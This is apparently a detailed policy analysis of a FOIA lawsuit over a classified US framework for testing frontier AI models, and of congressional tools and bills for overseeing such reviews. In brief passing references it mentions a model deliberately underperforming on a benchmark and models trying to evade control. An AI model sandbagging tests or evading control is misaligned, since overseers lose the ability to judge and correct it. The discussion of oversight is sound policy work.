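On 15 September the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request. It now wanted the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for every record naming a company officials had invited or considered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the group and the administration had reached an agreement that month.

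ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It withheld 30 records, 60 pages in total, and maintained that it could not separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny summarised the index:

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
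| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index shows that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern early access. ONCD pointed to only one document on the legal authority behind both programmes, a draft written nine days before the president signed the order. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies gave companies no such document or the search missed it. The group could ask the judge to examine the search.

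As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. The government needs only one exemption that covers a passage to withhold it, so the group has to defeat all three exemptions claimed for the framework, at least for some of the text.

### Is the framework properly classified?

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under the president's rules. Those rules, in Executive Order 13526 of 2009, require an authorised official to decide that disclosure could be expected to damage national security. In its letter, ONCD predicted "grave damage", which is close to the "exceptionally grave damage" standard for top secret material.

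Protect Democracy has two main replies: Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. People normally need a security clearance to see classified material. If the companies' staff had no clearance, either officials broke their own rules or the framework was not classified that day.

Both replies are useful, but neither settles the matter. Executive Order 14409 does not forbid officials from classifying the framework. The 2009 rules even let them classify a record after someone requests it under FOIA, if they have not already released it to the public and a senior official directs the decision.

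Courts also defer considerably to officials. The D.C. Circuit (2025) repeated its usual test, under which an agency can win on sworn statements alone if they are reasonably specific, the information logically fits the exemption, and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. On national security, judges give substantial weight to officials' predictions of harm and generally ask only whether they are plausible.

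A 2013 case concerned a paper that the US Trade Representative had classified, which explained how American negotiators interpreted the phrase "in like circumstances". The trade office had already shared the paper with the other governments in the talks. A district judge found the claimed harm implausible and ordered the paper's release. The appeals court reversed the decision because it thought the trade office was better placed to judge how disclosure would affect negotiations. So the government can show a document to outsiders in confidence and still keep it from the public.

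Informal remarks rarely help a requester either. In 2021 the same appeals court ruled that a tweet by President Trump mentioning payments to Syrian rebels did not force the CIA to say whether it had records of any such payments. The White House official who appeared to call the AI framework unclassified in August was anonymous, so a judge may give the remark little weight.

The AI case is still better for the requester than those two. The government had classified the trade paper before the dispute, and the tweet case was about whether a programme existed. In the AI case, there is real doubt about whether the framework was classified when officials showed it to companies. A judge could require a sworn statement of who classified it, when, and at what level. The 2009 rules also require officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so the judge could ask about each paragraph.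 The framework is only seven pages long, so the judge could also read it in private.

ONCD's claim that it cannot release even one sentence is the hardest part to defend. The framework carries out a public order and presumably repeats some of its terms, such as the 30-day limit. Officials can sometimes classify a collection of harmless facts because of what the facts reveal together, but they would have to explain what an enemy could learn from details such as a deadline or a definition.

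Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group is not seeking classified information, and it specifically excludes the benchmarks and the coverage threshold. This concession makes the request look reasonable, but it also means the group can win only by showing that at least part of the framework is not properly classified.

A request for the threshold itself would almost certainly fail. Executive Order 14409 classifies the process that sets it, and a 1959 law separately lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. Courts have interpreted that law broadly.

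### The cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law that encourages companies to exchange information about hacking. The Act's main secrecy provision covers a "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" shared with the federal government under the Act. An indicator might be a description of malicious software, and a defensive measure might be a technique for blocking it.

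The framework does not fit this provision well. The provision protects information that comes to the government, but the government wrote the framework itself and then showed it to companies. A definition of "covered model" is also neither a sign of an attack nor a way to stop one. ONCD could argue that the text includes technical advice from companies, since they sent edits to an earlier draft. That might justify redacting a paragraph on how to secure a model, but not the remaining pages.

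The law may fit the messages about trusted partners slightly better, because ONCD could describe giving defenders early access to a model as part of a defensive measure. But a partner's name does not describe a threat or a technique, so the government has a better chance with its claim of commercial confidentiality.

Judges defer less to the executive on Exemption 3 than on classification, because what a statute covers is a legal question. If Exemption 1 failed for part of the framework, Exemption 3 would probably not protect much of that part.

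### Customer lists and commercial confidence

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or company. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amount each store took in food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that releasing such figures would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

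The partners' names came from customer lists, a standard example of information that businesses keep private. The group can reply that the government made the final selection. But releasing the selected names would still reveal some of each company's customers, so the government will probably withhold most of the names.

Even with the names removed, the 46 pages of messages could show how many partners officials approved for each model, on what dates and under what conditions. Those details would help outsiders look for favouritism, though they could not check individual partners. ONCD would need to explain why it could not black out the names and release the rest.

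Exemption 4 cannot protect the criteria for choosing partners if officials wrote those criteria themselves. The framework may contain the criteria, and ONCD did not claim Exemption 4 for it.

### Is the framework a rule or advice?

Exemption 5 covers internal or interagency memoranda and letters that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD's letter relies on three privileges. The deliberative process privilege protects advice and debate before a decision. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, and the presidential communications privilege protects advice to the president and the president's close advisers.

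The Supreme Court limited this exemption in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). When someone complains about unfair treatment at work, the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel decides whether to bring a case. Sears sought the internal memoranda explaining those decisions. The Court ordered the release of memoranda explaining decisions not to bring a case, because those decisions ended the matter. It let the office withhold memoranda directing staff to start a case, because they were written to prepare for litigation.

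Under the working-law doctrine, an agency can keep its debate about a rule private, but not the rule it then applies. Otherwise, an agency could create secret law by labelling its rules as internal advice.

The framework looks much more like a rule than advice. Officials finished it, gave it a date and explained it to companies they expected to follow it. The government could argue that a voluntary framework is not law. In a 1980 case, the Energy Department similarly argued that legal memoranda it had sent to its auditors were nonbinding, but the appeals court in Washington ordered their release because the auditors used them as guidance in practice. If officials use the framework's definition to decide which models to review, a judge could treat the framework the same way.

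A simpler objection is that Exemption 5 is for communications inside the government. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover papers that Native American tribes had exchanged with the department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies also have their own interests in how officials review their models, so the government will struggle to call the final text an internal document after showing it to them.

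Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has also requested the framework under FOIA. He told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege. His claim is too broad, because an agency can claim the presidential communications privilege for advice it prepared for the president. But the privilege applies poorly to a document written for companies. In 2013 a district judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, which the White House had circulated to agencies as policy. The AI framework was shared more widely than that directive, because it also went outside the government.

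The working-law doctrine will not help the group obtain the draft executive order. The draft dates from nine days before the signing, so it is part of the deliberations, and discussions with Justice Department lawyers are legal advice. Even a finished legal opinion can stay secret. In 2014 the appeals court let the Justice Department withhold an opinion on the FBI's access to telephone records because the FBI had not adopted it as its own policy.

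The Justice Department is withholding a memorandum on an embarrassing subject, in which the attorney general, Pam Bondi, concluded that President Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. A press-freedom group requested the memorandum in May 2025. The department refused in November 2026, citing the same three privileges that ONCD claims, according to Truthout's *DOJ Refuses to Release Memo Justifying Trump's $400 Million Jet*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026), a White House official defended the refusal as "standard procedure" for advice from cabinet members.

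Under *Sears*, an agency that publicly adopts a legal memorandum as the reason for its decision can no longer use these privileges to withhold it as advice. The administration has not publicly explained which law supports the framework, so it has not adopted any such memorandum, and its legal advice is easier to protect.

### What *Milner* means for AI tests

Until 2011, agencies could withhold internal manuals more broadly under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". For thirty years, judges in Washington had let agencies use it for almost any internal document that could help someone evade the law.

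The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, wanted maps and data showing how far an explosion at the base might spread. The Navy argued that the information could help an attacker. The Court accepted that the worry might be serious but held, 8–1, that the word "personnel" limits the exemption to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. Officials who wanted to protect other information could classify it if it qualified, use another exemption or ask Congress for a new law.

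FOIA has no exemption for the best reason to hide a benchmark, which is that models can learn the answers. The NSA can classify a cyber test that reveals intelligence methods, but an ordinary set of coding problems at a civilian agency such as CAISI might not qualify for classification. If a company supplied the problems in confidence, Exemption 4 could protect them. FOIA also has an exemption for law enforcement techniques, but CAISI does not enforce the law.

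A requester could therefore have a reasonable claim to unclassified test items that the government should keep secret. Officials might respond by classifying more of their testing, which would also prevent disclosure of the description and the scoring rules. A statute that exempted only test items in current use from disclosure would remove that incentive.

### What a lawsuit can obtain, and how late

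FOIA is slow even for simple requests. Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute) reports that the government received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and that its backlog also reached a record. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

Suing does not always speed things up much. In a case that began in 2025, the State Department was still searching for records in March 2026, according to American Oversight's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Agencies often agree to a monthly quota instead of a completion date. In another case, the White House Office of Management and Budget promised to process at least 500 pages a month (OMB, 2025). The request for the Qatar memorandum was refused after nearly 18 months.

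By these standards, the group that requested the AI framework got its answer quickly, in 12 weeks. The lawsuit probably helped, since ONCD had given no date in August. America First Legal's *Complaint* (2026) shows that a conservative group also sued over a FOIA request to ONCD earlier in the year. Only 60 pages are at issue, so the volume of records no longer justifies delay.

The argument over exemptions will take longer. Each side normally asks the judge to rule without a trial, and the written arguments alone can take several months. A decision by mid-2027 would be fairly quick, and an appeal could add a year or more. If the judge ordered disclosure, the government would probably ask to keep the records secret during the appeal, since nobody can undo a release.

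The group's most likely gain is a partly redacted framework, which might show the procedure, the deadlines and perhaps the definition of a covered model. The group could also get the partner messages with the names removed. It is unlikely to get the legal advice, and it has not asked for the threshold. If the judge accepts that officials properly classified the whole framework, even the procedure will stay secret.

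A victory could also come too late to help developers much, because officials can rewrite the framework at any time. The lawsuit covers the version dated 31 July, so anyone who wanted a later one might have to file a new request and wait again. An old version would still help people judge past decisions, and a ruling that the framework was working law would make it harder to withhold its replacement.

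Courts can act much faster when Congress has ordered publication directly. By law, the budget office must post the documents that control how agencies spend their money. In 2025 it took them offline, and two groups sued in April. On 21 July a judge ordered it to restore them. *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management* (Elsheikh, Alpert and Vayda, 2025) reports that the appeals court refused on 9 August to suspend the order, citing Congress's superior power over spending. Congress's power is less clearly superior in national security, so a similar law about AI reviews might face more resistance.

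That victory still left a gap, because the office could place some of the details in separate spending plans. In the companion case, the judge found that at least 131 of 2,245 documents approved between March and September 2025 incorporated such plans (Elsheikh, Alpert and colleagues, 2025, *Protect Democracy Project v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget*). Before then, fewer than one document in 400 had used them. A law requiring officials to publish an AI framework would have to cover the framework's attachments too.

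## How can a legislature find out what the executive is doing?

Congress does not need FOIA to ask for the 2026 framework. By its own terms, FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so ONCD cannot use the exemptions it claimed against Protect Democracy to refuse a congressional committee. The president can still refuse a committee by claiming executive privilege, a constitutional power to keep some communications confidential. The more immediate obstacle in 2026 was that most of the members asking about the framework belonged to the minority party.

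The table lists Congress's tools in rough order of force.

| Tool | Who can use it | Usual time | What the executive can refuse | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Weeks, often with no reply | Everything | Bad publicity |
| Briefing | Any member can ask, but officials mostly deal with committees and party leaders | Days to months | The briefing or any question | Bad publicity, or a hearing |
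| Hearing | The committee's chair | Weeks | To attend voluntarily, or to answer some questions | A subpoena |
| Audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Committees and their senior members; other members wait longer | Several months to over a year | Some intelligence records, and others that the White House certifies as too sensitive | A report to Congress, possibly a lawsuit |
| Inspector general's review | The inspector general, sometimes after a member asks | Months to years | Some national security reviews | An explanation to Congress |
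| Report required by law | Both chambers, by passing a statute | The statute sets a deadline, which agencies often miss | Nothing, though details may go in a classified annex | A hearing or a smaller budget |
| Hold on a nominee | Any senator | Until the senator relents or the majority forces a vote | Everything | The nominee waits |
| Subpoena | A committee majority, or its chair if the rules allow | Weeks to issue, months to negotiate | Whatever the president claims is privileged | A contempt vote or a lawsuit |
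| Contempt | A majority of the chamber | Weeks to vote, years in court | To prosecute its own officials | A lawsuit or, in theory, arrest |

### The letters of 2026

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2017 that only the chambers of Congress and their committees, usually acting through a chair, have authority to oversee the executive. Under that advice, agencies can choose whether to answer letters from other members.

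Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June, six days after it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) contains their twelve questions, including whether officials had asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model before issuing the order. An answer would have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and David Sacks. The members also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice steps that, in their reading, the 2018 export-control act requires. They gave the department eight days to respond and offered to hear the answers in a classified session.

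Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, asking for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This is a form of tiered disclosure, since officials could have explained the procedure publicly and kept anything about the tests in the annex. The nine questions in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, the officials who decide, and how a company can contest a decision. The senators also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk.

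The senators also asked how officials document the changes they ask a developer to make, including informal requests. If officials keep no record of a telephone call, a committee can later rely only on the participants' memories.

In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry influence on its AI framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). They had grounds to ask because AI companies had sent edits to a draft that the public has never seen.

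A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to the White House task force on super intelligence, mostly to recommend policy. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted faster work on safety standards, enough money and expertise for CAISSI (the renamed CAISI), and independent testing by government laboratories and qualified outsiders.

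No reply to any of these letters had become public by early December, though officials may have replied privately. The five senators' deadline passed in early September, and the framework was still confidential that month, according to CBS News.

Republican Senator Jim Banks also sent the Treasury written questions about federal oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Todd Young, another Republican, wrote to ask for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers, according to Gold's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026).

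Senator Ted Budd is the only one of these writers who got roughly what he asked for. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model three weeks later. The letter may have helped, since it came from the president's own party, but newspapers had already reported the halt in publication, and officials may have meant the halt to be temporary.

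### Briefings and hearings

In a briefing, officials choose what to tell members and usually leave no document behind. They can discuss classified material if the room is secure. Members of Congress can receive it without a security clearance because of the office they hold, but their staff need one.

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on how officials were testing powerful AI models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the briefing took place. In July 2023, when Schumer led the majority, defence, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI. Defense Daily reported his reaction in *Classified AI Briefing to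 Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*.

Companies can brief Congress too. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The briefings predate the framework, but a committee could ask the same companies what they heard at the White House on 4 August.

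A public hearing puts an official on the record, usually under the threat of prosecution for lying. The chair decides whether to hold one and whom to invite. In June Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its Republican chairman for a hearing with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing*, 2026). The committee held a hearing on 3 December about Nvidia and chip exports, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came off the witness list beforehand. Both chambers' rules let the minority call its own witnesses on one day of a hearing. This helps the minority hear from outside experts, but an official can decline the invitation.

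### Audits, required reports and holds

GAO could examine the AI reviews without publishing anything about the tests. For example, it could count the models officials had reviewed, check whether they met the 30-day limit, and compare how they chose trusted partners for different companies. Some of its auditors have high security clearances. GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from its chair, which makes an audit one of the minority's better options. In October Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked GAO to investigate a government drug-price website, according to National Law Review's *The Blue Tsunami*. No request for an audit of the AI framework has become public.

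If an agency withholds records, GAO can make a formal demand, wait 20 days, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. But it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and the NSA could try to describe its model tests that way. GAO also lost its best-known records case in 2002, when a judge dismissed its suit for the names of industry figures who had met with Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, for lack of standing. In 2017 Congress restated GAO's right to sue, so a new case might go better.

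Inspectors general work inside agencies and can usually see the agency's records. The NSA, Treasury and Commerce Department each have one. The White House does not, so no inspector general covers ONCD, which answered the request for the framework. The defense secretary can also stop an NSA review to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to Congress. Inspectors general have less job security than they once did. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

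Congress can avoid repeated requests by requiring regular reports by law. The 2018 export-control act requires a report by 31 December each year, and the one due in 2026 covers the period of the June order. Congress has not required similar reports on the reviews under Executive Order 14409.

A single senator can also pressure an agency by placing a hold on a nominee, which means telling party leaders that the senator will object to a quick vote. In April 2025 Ron Wyden placed a hold on the nominee to lead CISA because the agency would not publish an unclassified report on weaknesses in telephone networks. In July, after the Senate passed a bill requiring publication, CISA said it would release the report. Holds weakened later that year, when the Senate began confirming groups of lower-ranking nominees in a single vote.

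### Why a minority can ask but seldom compel

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. House committees issue them by majority vote, and most have given their chairs the power to issue them alone. Senate committees' rules vary, and some require the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote. The minority cannot issue a subpoena by itself in either chamber. A party that controls both the White House and Congress can therefore block most inquiries that would embarrass the president.

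Two statutes give the minority party a legal basis for demanding information from the executive. The "seven member" statute, 5 U.S.C. 2954, dates from 1928 and requires an executive agency to give any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, information on matters within the committee's jurisdiction.

The statute does not say what happens if the agency refuses. In 2017 House Democrats used it to request records about the government's lease of a Washington hotel building to a Trump company, and they sued when the agency refused. An appeals court ruled in December 2020 that they could bring the case. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, but the members dropped the suit, and in 2023 the Court vacated the ruling. If an agency refused a request for the AI framework, members would have to litigate again whether they can sue. ONCD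 might also argue that, as a White House office, it is not an "executive agency" under this law, so a request to the Treasury or the Defense Department would be safer.

Section 4820(h) of the export-control act is the stronger provision. It requires the Commerce Department to give information it obtains under the act to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. In a statement about a joint request with Warren, the office of Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, interprets this as covering licence applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision. In July a Commerce official said the department had given Congress a confidential list of applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

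Either of them could ask for the evidence behind the June order to Anthropic, such as the Amazon researchers' report, and for the security commitments that ended the dispute. Commerce might reply that a letter it wrote is not information it "obtained". The provision less clearly covers the 2026 framework, because officials wrote it under an executive order, not the export-control act.

Members who receive confidential information this way may not disclose it unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. The minority can therefore read the records but needs votes from the majority to publish them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000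 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The release came during a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive that had angered both parties. The AI framework has not yet caused anything similar.

### The two-year fight over Don McGahn

A subpoena does not guarantee an answer either. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, to testify about the president's attempts to control the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump told him not to appear, and the House sued in August.

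That November, a district judge ordered McGahn to testify. In February 2020 a panel of the appeals court in Washington ruled that courts could not hear the dispute. The full court reversed that decision in August, but the panel then dismissed the case because no statute authorised the House to sue. The full court agreed to consider that question too, but the House settled with the new Biden administration before it could do so. McGahn testified in private on 4 June 2021, over 25 months after the subpoena.

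If a committee subpoenaed a White House official in February 2027 and the dispute took as long as the McGahn case, the official would testify in the spring of 2029, after the current presidential term ends. The McGahn case also did not settle whether the House can sue to enforce a subpoena without a statute authorising it to do so. A statute lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in court, but not against officials who refuse on the basis of an authorised claim of government privilege.

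Contempt of Congress is punishable by up to a year in prison. However, the Justice Department brings the charges, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold material on the president's instructions. It declined to prosecute two attorneys general, William Barr in 2019 and Merrick Garland in 2024. Each chamber can also have a person arrested for contempt, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

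Most disputes end in a compromise, because both sides want to avoid years in court. An agency may let committee staff read a document without keeping a copy, or show them a redacted version first. Such an arrangement would suit the 2026 framework, since the White House has already shown it to companies in a similar way.

### Getting the records from companies

Committees may find it easier to question companies than officials. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* expects investigators to turn to companies if the administration resists, because companies risk more by refusing. A company has no executive privilege of its own, and the Senate's enforcement statute applies to private parties.

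AI companies should have copies of some records that ONCD is withholding. They received the 28 messages about which trusted partners could have early access, and some of them edited a draft of the framework. They were not allowed to keep the final text, but their employees could testify about what it said. A committee could also ask OpenAI exactly how officials requested the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which would show whether the company had felt free to refuse.

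The executive might go to court to stop a company from complying with a committee's subpoena. In 1976 the Justice Department sued AT&T to stop it from giving a House subcommittee records of the government's requests for national security wiretaps. The appeals court sent the executive and the House back to negotiate instead of ruling for either. A committee would also have to protect classified material and trade secrets, or companies might stop joining voluntary reviews.

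### What the new majority plans for 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. They gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) lists the voluntary review of frontier models among the likely subjects of investigation, because the executive set it up on its own authority.

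That is a prediction, and lawmakers have much else to investigate besides the framework. Lau and colleagues describe an oversight agenda that includes the Nvidia scandal, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and federal agencies' surveillance tools. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' promises, and many of the latest ones are about Nvidia and its chief executive. The Democrats' interest in chip exports could still lead them to the framework, since the Commerce Department bureau that handles those exports also sent the June letter to Anthropic.

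The work may also be divided among committees, with none overseeing all of it. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes responsibility for AI as scattered across committees that rarely act together. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, the homeland security committees oversee CISA, and others oversee the Treasury, export controls and NIST. Each could learn its own agency's part in a decision without learning how officials reached it together.

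A select committee on AI could request records from all the agencies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the meantime, several committees could send the agencies the same questions and compare the answers.

### What a member can say after a secret briefing

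A member who reads the framework in a secure room may conclude that it is badly written but be unable to explain why in public. Senator Jay Rockefeller faced a similar problem with NSA surveillance. After a briefing in July 2003, he wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand because he could not show the matter to a typist. He was not a lawyer or a technician and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He put a copy of the letter in a safe. The public learned of the letter more than two years later, after a newspaper had revealed the programme.

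In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden publicly warned the Senate that when Americans discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not say what the interpretation was. It allowed the bulk collection of telephone records, which stayed secret until the Snowden leak two years later.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could read the framework aloud on the Senate floor without being prosecuted. The Senate could still punish the senator, and officials might stop sharing secrets with the committee. The intelligence committees also have a formal process for publishing classified information over the president's objection, which ends in a vote of the full chamber. In 2018 the House committee used the first stage of this process to release a memo about FBI surveillance,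 but Trump had agreed to the release.

Secret briefings can even help the executive, because officials can later claim that Congress knew about a policy and did not object. Members can reduce that risk by asking for an answer in two parts, one public and one classified, as the five senators did in August. They could criticise a missing deadline or a vague definition publicly and discuss the threshold in private. If officials classified the whole answer, members could at least tell the public that officials had refused to separate the two parts.

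### Does oversight change what agencies do?

Some evidence suggests that oversight changes what agencies do. In *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), the law professor Brian Feinstein found that problems at agencies were less likely to recur if Congress had held an oversight hearing on them. Committees may have chosen problems that agencies were already willing to fix, so the hearings probably explain only part of the difference. GAO reports that agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years, though that figure partly reflects its preference for recommendations that agencies can realistically follow.

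Neither measure covers classified programmes, where oversight has a worse history. Some members of Congress knew about the telephone-records surveillance programme for years, but it ended only after the public found out. A committee that cannot publish its findings cannot use voters or the press to pressure an agency.

Congress is also short of people who can judge a technical test. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, wrote long studies for committees until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. GAO created a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. Fellowship programmes lend committees a few computer scientists, usually for about a year.

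Security clearance limits make the shortage worse. A senator can have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, while aides in House members' own offices generally cannot get that access. The House's new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to assess incidents using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence, but a caucus is informal and cannot issue subpoenas.

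Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A committee lawyer could tell from the framework's text whether it gave companies a deadline or an appeal, but the committee would need cleared specialists to find out whether the classified benchmark had enough independent tasks or whether a model had deliberately done badly on it. It would probably have to borrow those specialists from GAO or a national laboratory.

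## How can a legislature constrain or direct executive control over AI?

Congress can pass a law, attach conditions to an agency's funding, cancel a rule or let a temporary power expire. Letting a power expire requires no vote, but the other three normally need the president's signature. In September 2026 President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI because existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will usually need Republican help to turn their bills into law.

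### What a statute can settle

A statute could fill the main gaps that Executive Order 14409 leaves. It would name the body that evaluates models and the official who decides, both of which the White House can now change at will. It would also list which parts of the framework officials must publish, such as the definition of a covered model and the rules for choosing trusted partners, and set a deadline. To protect the tests, it could exempt test items in current use from FOIA.

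The law could also require the safeguards that De Mooy proposed for developers: written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, and a deadline after which developers can release the model if officials have not acted.

Congress would have to amend export law as well. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under the Export Control Reform Act, and Congress has exempted decisions under that Act from most ordinary court review. If a new law covered only the voluntary review, officials could meet every deadline and then block the same model by sending a letter. The Atlantic Council article concedes that a statute cannot stop a later administration from acting differently, but argues that the statute would give courts a clear standard to enforce.

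### The bills before Congress

The most ambitious proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (Your AI Reference, 2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, in exchange for binding federal audits of the largest developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also write CAISI into law and have it certify the private auditors.

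In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would give the supervising role to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Trahan has been rewriting it since and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues.

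The Senate's milder *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let CAISI develop benchmarks and voluntary standards, and would create testing facilities that draw on the national laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it, and MeriTalk notes that an earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024.

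DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that Obernolte and Trahan took text from this bill, under which the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish but would give its director little protection, because the commerce secretary answers to the president.

Two narrower bills cover incident reporting and testing. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House, 2026), by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department when a model tries to evade control or shows certain dangerous abilities. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before releasing an advanced model.

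Senator Maria Cantwell unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had argued at an earlier hearing that federal agencies, including the national laboratories, must lead testing of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*).

Members also attach AI provisions to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. A House subcommittee's draft for fiscal 2027 included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department, as Brown described in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*. By late November most of the debate was about chip exports.

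| Proposal | Who evaluates | Published criteria | Deadlines | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
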